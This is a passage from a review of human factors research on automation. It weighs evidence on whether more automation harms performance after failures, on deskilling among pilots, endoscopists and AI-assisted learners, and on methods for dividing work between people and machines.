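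The −0.90 comes from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, both from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. The other four have no return-to-manual result in the paper's table. The two Berlin experiments also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average for the remaining seven is −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero on the same test (t is about −1.2).

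One of the two is by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to diagnose it, order the right repair and keep the system stable by hand while the repair took place. There were four groups of 14. One worked without an aid throughout, and each of the others had one of these aids:

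- An aid that gave a diagnosis.
- An aid that gave a diagnosis and listed the actions to take.
- An aid that gave a diagnosis, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed.

Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. All of them worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three.

Students with an aid made the correct diagnosis about 100% of the time, compared with 91% for the group without one. The aid that carried out the actions helped most. Students using it ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aids, and oxygen was out of range for less time. After the aids were withdrawn, no group was worse at diagnosis than before. Students who had used either of the other two aids controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, presumably because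 they had practised. Students whose aid had carried out the actions controlled it slightly worse than at the start.

This pattern gives a tau of −0.82 and puts the loss one stage later than the claimed boundary. Adding a list of recommended actions to the diagnosis did no measurable harm. The students' performance fell relative to the others' in the manual work that the automation had done for them. The effect was weak, and it reached significance in a comparison that combined the first two groups. Even so, it means that at most one of the two experiments supports the boundary's location for return-to-manual performance.

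Manzey and colleagues also had each aid give a false diagnosis, its first, at the end of the fourth block. It misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions to take, and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried the actions out. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students with an aid were therefore much more likely to get the diagnosis wrong, but the degree of automation made no detectable difference. In the icing and targeting experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and colleagues, by contrast, wrong advice did more harm when it recommended an action. With only 14 students in each group, the experiment by Manzey and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference.

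Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong. In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped after the false diagnosis, and the students were asked what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 had followed the diagnosis. Of these, six had not checked everything, four had checked everything but could not correctly recall what the readings showed, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid.

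The aid misled 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier false diagnosis. Trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but students who had seen the early failure kept checking more thoroughly.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) gave a fuller account of their experiment with licensed nuclear crews. The crews used a computerised system that could automate varying amounts of the work of following a written procedure. As the degree of automation increased, situation awareness rose and workload did not change. The predicted loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

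Skraaning and Jamieson described the task in more detail in a rejoinder to their critics. The crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then activated the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later activated it again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant. The scenario had four versions, and each crew worked with all four degrees of automation.

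Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the relief valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. An aid built for managing faults might well help people handle one while it is working, and more of it might help more.

They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. (Jamieson and Skraaning had listed its routine result as zero in 2018.) An earlier experiment in another nuclear simulator did measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that more automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This experiment therefore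 found no trade-off, but its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics suggest there were only about six participants.

The main experiment was also small, with eight crews. At that size, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is somewhat larger than its standard deviation across crews. Skraaning and Jamieson respond that they added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They report 94% power for this analysis. How reassuring that is depends on the effect size they assumed, but the larger analysis does make a big effect less likely.

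The awareness result is harder to interpret. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In 2024, Endsley added that operators might have worked out what mattered only by the end. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that the crews had to keep in mind throughout. They developed the questionnaire as a simpler substitute for an eye-tracking measure that had correlated moderately with an established awareness test. That correlation supports the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire, so the finding that awareness rose is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

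The crews' own opinions were closer to the prediction, as they reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight, while Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that unfamiliarity with the automation or a dislike of it could explain the ratings. Operators may also have noticed a real difficulty and worked harder to compensate for it.

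Endsley also argued that the crews would have stopped being surprised after their first stuck valve. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the order of conditions was random and that the solution was far from obvious, since some crews never found it. This shows that the problem remained difficult, but the crews could still have come to expect it. Endsley also suggested that the lack of competing tasks protected the crews. Skraaning and Jamieson's reply to this is stronger, because the operators had to monitor the plant and deal with several problems in parallel.

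The two sides also disagree about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Endsley says more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, by an amount that depends on factors such as training, display design and competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson think the effect's supporters present it as a general rule, and that the model should include these conditions if the effect depends on them. Endsley's version is more plausible, but less useful to a designer until somebody measures how much each condition matters.

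A rail signalling experiment also leaves the question open. In 2015 Nora Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation, from signallers controlling the movement of every train to a program setting routes from the timetable. With more automation, signallers reported less workload in both normal and disrupted conditions, and their performance varied least at the highest level. But the automation kept running during the disruptions, so this experiment, like the nuclear one, mainly shows how people cope with problems while the automation is available.

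### What counts as an automation failure

Suppose a procedure system is helping a crew shut down a pump. The system could fail completely, and the crew would have to continue by hand. It could give an instruction to close the wrong valve, and the crew would have to notice the mistake. Or the right valve could stick, and the system would stop because it could not complete the step. More automation could make the first two cases worse, because the crew has had less practice or has stopped checking, but it might make the fault easier to find in the third case if the system shows why it stopped.

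Wickens and colleagues count the first two cases as automation failures. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that such a definition is too narrow, and support this with three aviation safety events. They propose three groups of failures:

- Elementary failures, in which the automation loses a function, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
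- Systemic failures, in which the automation's parts, inputs and surroundings work badly together, for example when a faulty sensor misleads a working program.
- Breakdowns in interaction, in which the design does not suit its users, for example because it has hidden modes.

The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot worked as designed, using the ship positions it received to hold the planned track. Under the narrow definition, one could say that it never failed, but that distinction would not have helped the ship's officers. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), who propose their own classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, similarly argue that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure, whatever caused it. Even Endsley, who agreed with most of the criticisms of the nuclear experiment, accepted the stuck valve as representative of many real failures.

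She objects to the new groups because nobody has shown that people respond differently to them. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and say they are now studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed. This is sensible advice for someone designing a display, but it does not help an experimenter choose which failures to test.

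Experimenters have tested a narrow range of automation failures. The rejoinder cites Kanaan and Donmez's review of research on automated driving, which matched 93 automation failure events to the three groups and found only two studies of systemic failures. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in aviation and defence, points to another limitation, which he says also applies to his own research. In most experiments, failures occur at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the field settings he has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will need to step in.

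### What a designer can infer

The evidence gives designers good reason to expect more automation to improve routine work, at least in simple tasks, but it does not show that failures become dangerous as soon as automation recommends actions. Designers would do better to start by asking what the operator would have to do after each kind of failure. If the operator would have to control the process by hand, automating the hands-on work is a particular concern, as it was in the life-support experiment. Endsley and Kaber found something similar in 1999. If wrong advice is the more likely problem, the icing and targeting experiments give more reason for caution about automated recommendations.

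The 2014 results cannot show whether the benefits of more automation outweigh its harms, because tau measures only how consistently results change. Suppose a more automated system saves two minutes on each of 1,000 routine jobs, then fails once and adds an hour to the recovery. The company still saves 1,940 minutes overall, but that may not justify the extra hour if the delay could let a reactor overheat. A designer needs estimates of the savings, the delay and the harm from the system in question.

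In a real plant, it may not be clear which of two situations involves more automation. In a 1998 simulator study, three technical experts classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce that classification from records of what the automatic controllers and the operators had done. They could arrive at almost any classification, depending on what they counted.

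Testing each version with the failures it is likely to have would avoid this difficulty, but such tests need many people. In the second life-support experiment, one earlier failure made students much harder to mislead, so each participant can be caught off guard only once. Suppose a first failure misleads 20% of operators with one version and 40% with another. A study would need about 80 operators per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few companies could spare 160 licensed operators for a study. A smaller test can still reveal that a display hides a failure or that nobody remembers how to take over, and the designer can correct those problems without knowing exactly how the two versions compare.

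## Which skills each type wears down and which it adds

In the life-support experiment, students whose aid had carried out repair actions for them were slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand afterwards, although they had used the aid for only two hours. Many operators work with automation for years and can lose skills they once had, which researchers call deskilling. People who start after the automation is installed may never learn those skills. Automation can also require new skills, such as predicting when it will change modes.

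Each effect needs different evidence. To show that operators have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same operators before and after they use the automation, and rule out other causes. To show that operators failed to acquire a skill, researchers have to compare them with people who learned without the automation. To find new demands, researchers have to study the work operators now do.

| Automation | What the operator practises less | What the operator needs more |
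|---|---|---|
| Detects and alerts | Searching for problems | Judging whether an alarm is true |
| Diagnoses and recommends | Working out causes and weighing options | Checking advice and knowing when it is likely to be wrong |
| Controls a process | Manual control and a feel for the process | Monitoring and taking over quickly |
| Has many modes | Keeping track of what comes next | Programming the modes and predicting their changes |
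| Carries out delegated tasks | Doing the whole task | Stating goals, setting permissions and checking results |

These entries follow from the work each type takes over. Researchers have tested only some of them, mostly with pilots and doctors.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. All had learned to fly on basic instruments. Eleven still turned off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director.

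Their hand flying was mostly intact. The clearest problem came when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. Pilots who steered by hand but used the flight director and the autothrottle missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. When they flew on basic instruments and moved the thrust levers themselves, they missed 2 of 32. Confusion about the autothrottle seems a likelier explanation than the one Casner and colleagues suggest, which is that the pace of this manoeuvre overwhelmed the pilots' manual skills. If that were the cause, the pilots should have done worse with less help. The Asiana pilots had also combined manual steering with automatic thrust.

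The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight. None of them practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

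The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument faults, without telling the pilots. When an altimeter malfunctioned, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of all the pilots set it off at least four times.

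The experiment can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before their years with automation. The test was also hard, because most of them had never flown to the airport and the copilot was not allowed to offer advice. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

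About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because pilots lose their skills when they think about something else instead of following what the computer is doing. But easily distracted pilots might also do badly on the day of the test, however much skill they have kept. A correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

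### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen, so the doctor does less of the searching unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before such a system arrived and the three months after, when the centres used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

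Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity, and the centres examined nearly twice as many patients in the second period, many of them from waiting lists. If these patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any decline in the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one.

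Without a comparison to similar centres that had no AI, nobody can tell how much of the six-point fall AI caused. If the rate at those centres had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, for example, something other than AI would explain four of the six points, and AI might have caused the other two. The rate in examinations that used AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the unaided rate before the centres adopted AI. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

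Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so it would be surprising if they lost a practised skill that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. Poor attention would need a different remedy from a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

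Two other studies found no decline. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama for three years with AI in half of the examination rooms. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 doctors in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

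The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval for the change from before to after runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the study does not rule out a loss close to the one in the Polish study.

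The Norwegian measure, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more, could also miss a loss of skill that the Polish one would detect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, notes that much of what AI adds is the detection of very small adenomas. If doctors became worse at spotting these, the Norwegian count would barely change. The Norwegian study had no comparison group either. Together, the three studies make a large and general loss of skill less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly judges that the evidence that relying on AI impairs doctors does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

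### Learning with automation

The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI and 39.5% with it. After they stopped using AI, the rate was 36.3%, which was no real improvement on the rate before AI once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors and patients. So the AI helped them without making them measurably better on their own. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they lost no skill either, but this is less reassuring for beginners than for experts, because beginners might have improved without AI in the roughly 17 months that, on average, separated the first and last periods.

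In 2011, Dietrich Manzey's group and surgeons in Leipzig taught 21 medical students to remove infected bone from behind the ear, using artificial skulls. The students had to avoid structures such as the facial nerve. Eleven practised with a navigation system that tracked the drill and stopped it at the edge of a safe area, while a comparison group of ten practised by hand. After five practice sessions, all the students operated without the system. Neither group injured the protected structures, and both had become faster and reported less workload.

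The researchers had expected students who practised with the system to learn less. Their result is encouraging, but the test could hardly have shown a difference in safety, because the 21 students had caused only three injuries in total before the practice sessions. The researchers describe the differences between the groups as very small. However, the difference in how much the quality of the finished operation improved was not small by the usual standards, although it was not statistically significant in this small sample.

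The design of the system may also have protected learning. It stopped the drill when it was in the wrong place, but the students still had to decide where to drill, and they could see the bone directly. An AI assistant that writes a program leaves the learner much less to do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. This comparison is weaker because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

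In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with different kinds of help or none. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and avoided giving the answer, largely prevented this loss. Automation therefore seems to interfere with learning when it does the part of the task that the learner needs to learn.

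### Manual practice and training on failures

When automation controls a process, operators can schedule time without it to maintain their skills. Lee and Seppelt mention pilots who turn off the autopilot for this reason. The results from Casner and colleagues suggest that this helps only with the skills the pilot uses during that time. A pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director and the computer's map gets little practice at reading the instruments or working out what comes next. Casner and colleagues recommend some flying on basic instruments and more frequent practice of navigation and fault diagnosis, which pilots could do partly on a computer-based simulator.

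Regulators already allow longer gaps in practice for some skills than for others. Casner and colleagues report that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments, which takes more mental work. These limits assume that pilots practise their skills whenever they fly, but flying no longer exercises every skill because automation does some of the tasks.

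Practising without automation gives worse results when the automation is better than the operator. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and reserves 100 for unaided practice. Doctors would then miss adenomas in about eight more patients than if they had used AI throughout. If the AI is out of service for only ten examinations a year, preventing a six-point fall in their unaided detection rate would help fewer than one patient. Unaided practice is more worthwhile if the same skill helps doctors use the AI well, for example by getting a clear view of the bowel wall. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of the missed adenomas. The Polish doctors already had plenty of unaided days, so it is also uncertain that such days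 prevent a decline.

Operators who use automation that gives advice need practice in catching its mistakes. In 2008 Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid. Some saw it fail during training, while the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This agrees with the life-support experiment, in which one false diagnosis made students less likely to follow the next.

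Ordinary airline training may not have the same effect. Seven of the 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. A pilot who recognises the exercise does not have to work out what is wrong. Trainers would have to vary the failures and present them without warning, which takes more simulator time.

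Casner and colleagues also consider asking pilots to monitor the automation more actively, for example by making their own rough estimate whenever the computer calculates where to begin the descent. This would exercise the right skill during ordinary flights, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. Another option is to return some tasks to the operator during normal work.

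### Changing what examinations test

Lee and Seppelt argue that automation often removes simple physical tasks and leaves difficult mental ones that look easy, so organisations provide less training when they should provide more. Certification can add to this problem, as the US Coast Guard's outdated radar examination shows. Suppose the exam had 100 questions, 75 of them on skills that newer radar had automated, and a pass mark of 70. A candidate who knew only the automated skills could pass with 75, while one who was excellent at interpreting traffic and applying the rules of the road, but had never learned the automated skills, would get at most 25.

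Dropping the old questions would go too far if officers still have to manage when the radar's automatic functions fail. An examination could instead have two parts with separate pass marks, one on working with the automation and one on working without it. The second part would need to test only the skills an operator would have time to use after a failure.

With AI coding agents, old and new skills are harder to separate. A developer who delegates a task writes less code but checks more, and checking code requires much of the knowledge that people gain by writing it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between the two groups was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. An employer who tests applicants only on how well they direct an agent could therefore hire people who can't tell when its code is wrong.

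## Choosing what to automate, how far and when

Training and examinations can prepare operators only for the work that designers leave them. Human factors researchers use the term "function allocation" for dividing work between people and machines. The oldest method compares people with machines one ability at a time.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines should divide the work of air navigation and traffic control. It contained eleven comparisons, which researchers now call Fitts's list:

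| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
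| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. At a waterworks that adds chlorine to drinking water, for example, a machine would measure the chlorine and run the pump, because this work is repetitive and precise. A person would deal with a burst main, which takes improvisation and judgement.

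Several entries in the Fitts list are out of date. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his colleagues expected changes like these, and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do in the future. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". De Winter and Dodou (2011) argue in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list has lasted because it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They treat the list as a theory that explains past decisions, and say it was never meant as a method for engineers. This is reasonable as history, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if its entries can change whenever machines improve. It also doesn't help a designer choose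 when a person and a machine do a task equally well or equally badly.

Lee and Seppelt object that any division of work into functions is partly arbitrary and can hide how the functions depend on each other. At the waterworks, an operator who hasn't followed the chlorine readings for weeks will find it harder to judge how a burst main affects them, even though measuring chlorine and handling a burst look like separate functions. Lee and Seppelt keep a looser version of the list, in which the person handles the big picture and the automation handles the details. This version can also mislead designers, because operators sometimes need a detail to see that their big picture is wrong, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did.

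### The substitution objection

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the whole approach. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes how people work, rather than just replacing a person in a job that otherwise stays the same, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy buys a robot that picks packets of medicine from the shelves. It is faster than the pharmacists and makes fewer picking errors, so by Fitts's list it should do the picking. But a pharmacist picking packets by hand could also notice that a dose looked odd for a child. With the robot, pharmacists lose that chance to check, and they also have to load the robot, clear jams and find out why a packet is missing. Comparing picking speeds would not reveal these changes. Dekker and Woods would rather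 designers asked how to make people and automation "get along together".

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the field Fitts helped to found, which tried to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared with. In reply to similar criticism, de Winter and Dodou point out that the foreword to the 1951 report warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. The report also urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automation and take over when it broke down. It predicted that pilots who relied too much on an autopilot might lose some manual skill, and it recommended active roles for operators. The substitution objection therefore applies more to using the list by itself than to the report it came from.

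Designers still have to decide which tasks to give to machines. A pharmacy, for example, has to decide whether to buy a robot, and de Winter and Dodou say that theories about cooperation don't give an explicit answer. Dekker and Woods therefore go too far in wanting developers to stop asking who does what, but their objection does show that the decision should rest on what the operator's remaining job will be like. A designer who gives a task to a machine is also predicting what that job will be, and can check the prediction before building anything.

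### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also start from the view that automation changes people's work, but they offer a procedure for dividing it. In outline, the designer does the following:

1. Choose which of the four stages of the task to automate.
2. Choose a level of automation for each stage.
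3. Predict the effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and change the stages or levels if the effects are bad.
4. Consider how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and change the design again if necessary.
5. Repeat the checks on the changed design.

At the waterworks, a designer might begin with automation that measures the chlorine, calculates a dose and requests the operator's approval. If it does this every ten minutes, the operator gets 144 requests a day and will probably start approving them unread. The designer therefore raises the level of automation, so that the system adjusts the dose by itself within a narrow range and requests approval only for doses outside it. The operator now gets less practice in setting doses, so the designer adds a weekly session of manual control.

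The designer next considers reliability. A dirty sensor might read too low, which would make the automation add too much chlorine. The designer fits a second sensor and has the automation stop adjusting the dose when the two disagree. But the operator must then take over without knowing which sensor is right. The designer discovers this problem by checking the human consequences again, and adds a quick hand test of the water.

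The procedure is useful mainly because it makes designers consider the operator before they settle the design. But it is less objective than Parasuraman claimed in *Designing automation for human use*. The steps don't specify how much skill a waterworks should give up for fewer requests, so two competent designers could choose different designs. The third step also requires designers to predict how each level of automation will affect the operator, and the level has been a poor predictor of this in realistic control rooms. Parasuraman wanted researchers to combine the model with quantitative ones.

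### Putting numbers on the choice

Expected-value analysis, which Sheridan and Parasuraman applied to automation in 2000, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the waterworks is choosing between two aids. One informs the operator of the dose the water needs, saves 4 units of cost per case and costs 200 units when it fails. The other sets the dose itself, saves 6 units per case and costs 1,000 when it fails. (All these numbers are invented.) If both fail with probability *p*, their average values per case are:

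Informing aid: 4 − 200*p*

Acting aid: 6 − 1,000*p*

The acting aid is better when its 2 extra units of saving exceed *p* times its 800 extra units of harm from failure, which happens only if *p* is below 2 ÷ 800, or 1 in 400.

| Failure rate | Informing aid, units per case | Acting aid, units per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 400 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 in 50 | 0 | −14.0 |

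Designers rarely know the failure rate as precisely as this calculation requires. Suppose the waterworks tests the acting aid on 500 cases and sees no failures. An aid that fails once in 200 cases, twice as often as it should, would have about an 8% chance of passing this test. One that fails once in 400 would have about a 29% chance. To cut that 29% chance to 5%, the waterworks would need about 1,200 cases without a failure, and those cases would have to resemble the ones the aid will meet in service.

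A designer can still choose an aid without knowing the true rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The informing aid is then worth 2.9 units per case on average, and the acting aid 0.5. The informing aid is the better choice, even though there is an even chance that the acting aid would turn out better, because the acting aid loses much more if the rate is 1 in 100. If the waterworks could learn the true rate before choosing, it could pick the better aid for that rate and average 3.5 units per case. That is a gain of 0.6 units per case, so over 10,000 cases, testing to find the rate is worth at most 6,000 units.

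The cost of a failure is uncertain too, because it depends on the operator. The average could be 1,000 units because operators catch 80% of the acting aid's failures before they do harm and each of the rest costs 5,000. If operators catch only 60% after a few years of watching the aid, the average doubles to 2,000, and the acting aid is better only if failures are rarer than 1 in 900. The analysis therefore needs an estimate of how well operators recover from failures, and the evidence on this is thin. The analysis can still show which estimate matters most. Here, the waterworks would learn more from testing whether operators notice a wrong dose than from measuring the time saved more exactly.

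### Interdependence analysis

Designers can use expected values to compare finished designs, but not to invent better ones. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to help with invention, as part of a method they call coactive design. For each step of a task, the designer asks how well one party could do it alone and how the other could help. The designer then uses the answers to work out what each party must be able to see, predict or change.

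Suppose a robot has to fetch a labelled box from a damaged shelf while a person watches through its camera.

| Step | The robot alone | The person's help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right box | Usually succeeds, but misreads dirty labels | Useful: can read the label on the video | The robot shows its choice before reaching, and the person can point to another box |
| Choose where to grip | Can't tell whether wet cardboard will hold | Essential: can judge which side is sound | A close view, and a way to mark a point on it |
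| Lift the box | Reliable | Little use: the video delay makes steering by hand too slow | The robot shows its planned path, and the person can stop it |

A designer using Fitts's list might have the robot find and lift the box and the person choose the grip. This could be sensible, but the designer might never think of showing which box the robot has chosen before it reaches. The analysis brings this out because it also covers help that is useful but not essential. The designer then repeats the analysis with the person doing each step and the robot helping, for example by keeping the arm away from the shelf while the person steers. This gives another way to do the job if the robot can't read any labels.

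With this method, a task with 200 steps and two arrangements needs 400 assessments, each of which depends on somebody's judgement of what the person and the machine can do. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) recommends the method for detailed design and prototype tests, when designers have data on those capabilities. For the early concept, it recommends starting with levels of automation to identify feasible divisions of work. This order is sensible because a detailed analysis would be wasted if the company dropped the design.

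### Simulating the operator and the automation together

A simulation can show how a division of work plays out over time. Lee and Seppelt recommend discrete event simulation, which factories use to find bottlenecks, for roughly estimating how automation will affect a complex system. In one simulation they cite, the automation took so long to engage, given how the surroundings changed, that the operator was better off working by hand.

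For example, suppose controlling a process by hand takes 10 seconds of an operator's attention per minute, supervising the automation takes 2, and switching it on takes 12. The automation saves 8 seconds a minute, so it has to run for 90 seconds to save the 12 seconds spent switching it on. If changing conditions force the operator to switch it off after a minute on average, the operator should leave it off, even if it controls the process perfectly. When several such tasks compete for the operator's attention and conditions change irregularly, the calculation is too complicated to do by hand, and a simulation becomes worthwhile.

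Designers who need a more detailed model of the operator can use ACT-R, a program based on psychological theory that simulates how a person perceives, remembers, decides and acts, in steps of about 50 milliseconds. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use it to test designs in which a driver and a car share control. Their method runs the simulated driver through many situations and builds a simpler model of how the driver responds. A second program then searches for a strategy the automation can use to keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. There may be no such strategy if, for example, the automation can only sound alerts and the driver ignores them. The designers can then add emergency braking and search again, or refine the driver model.

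The resulting guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore propose checking each strategy against the full ACT-R driver and correcting the simpler model where the two differ. They had not yet done this in their driving example, which was itself simplified. For now, such simulations are better for rejecting designs than for approving them. A failure with a simulated driver gives the designer a problem to investigate, but even if the design passes, a real driver may do something that the model leaves out.

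### Automating in stages over the years

Companies often automate a job gradually, and an improvement at one step can make the remaining work more dangerous. Kaber describes this risk for cars, where adaptive cruise control and lane keeping handle frequent, minor hazards while the driver remains responsible for rarer and harder ones. If drivers lose skill at handling the harder hazards faster than carmakers learn to automate them, safety can get worse.

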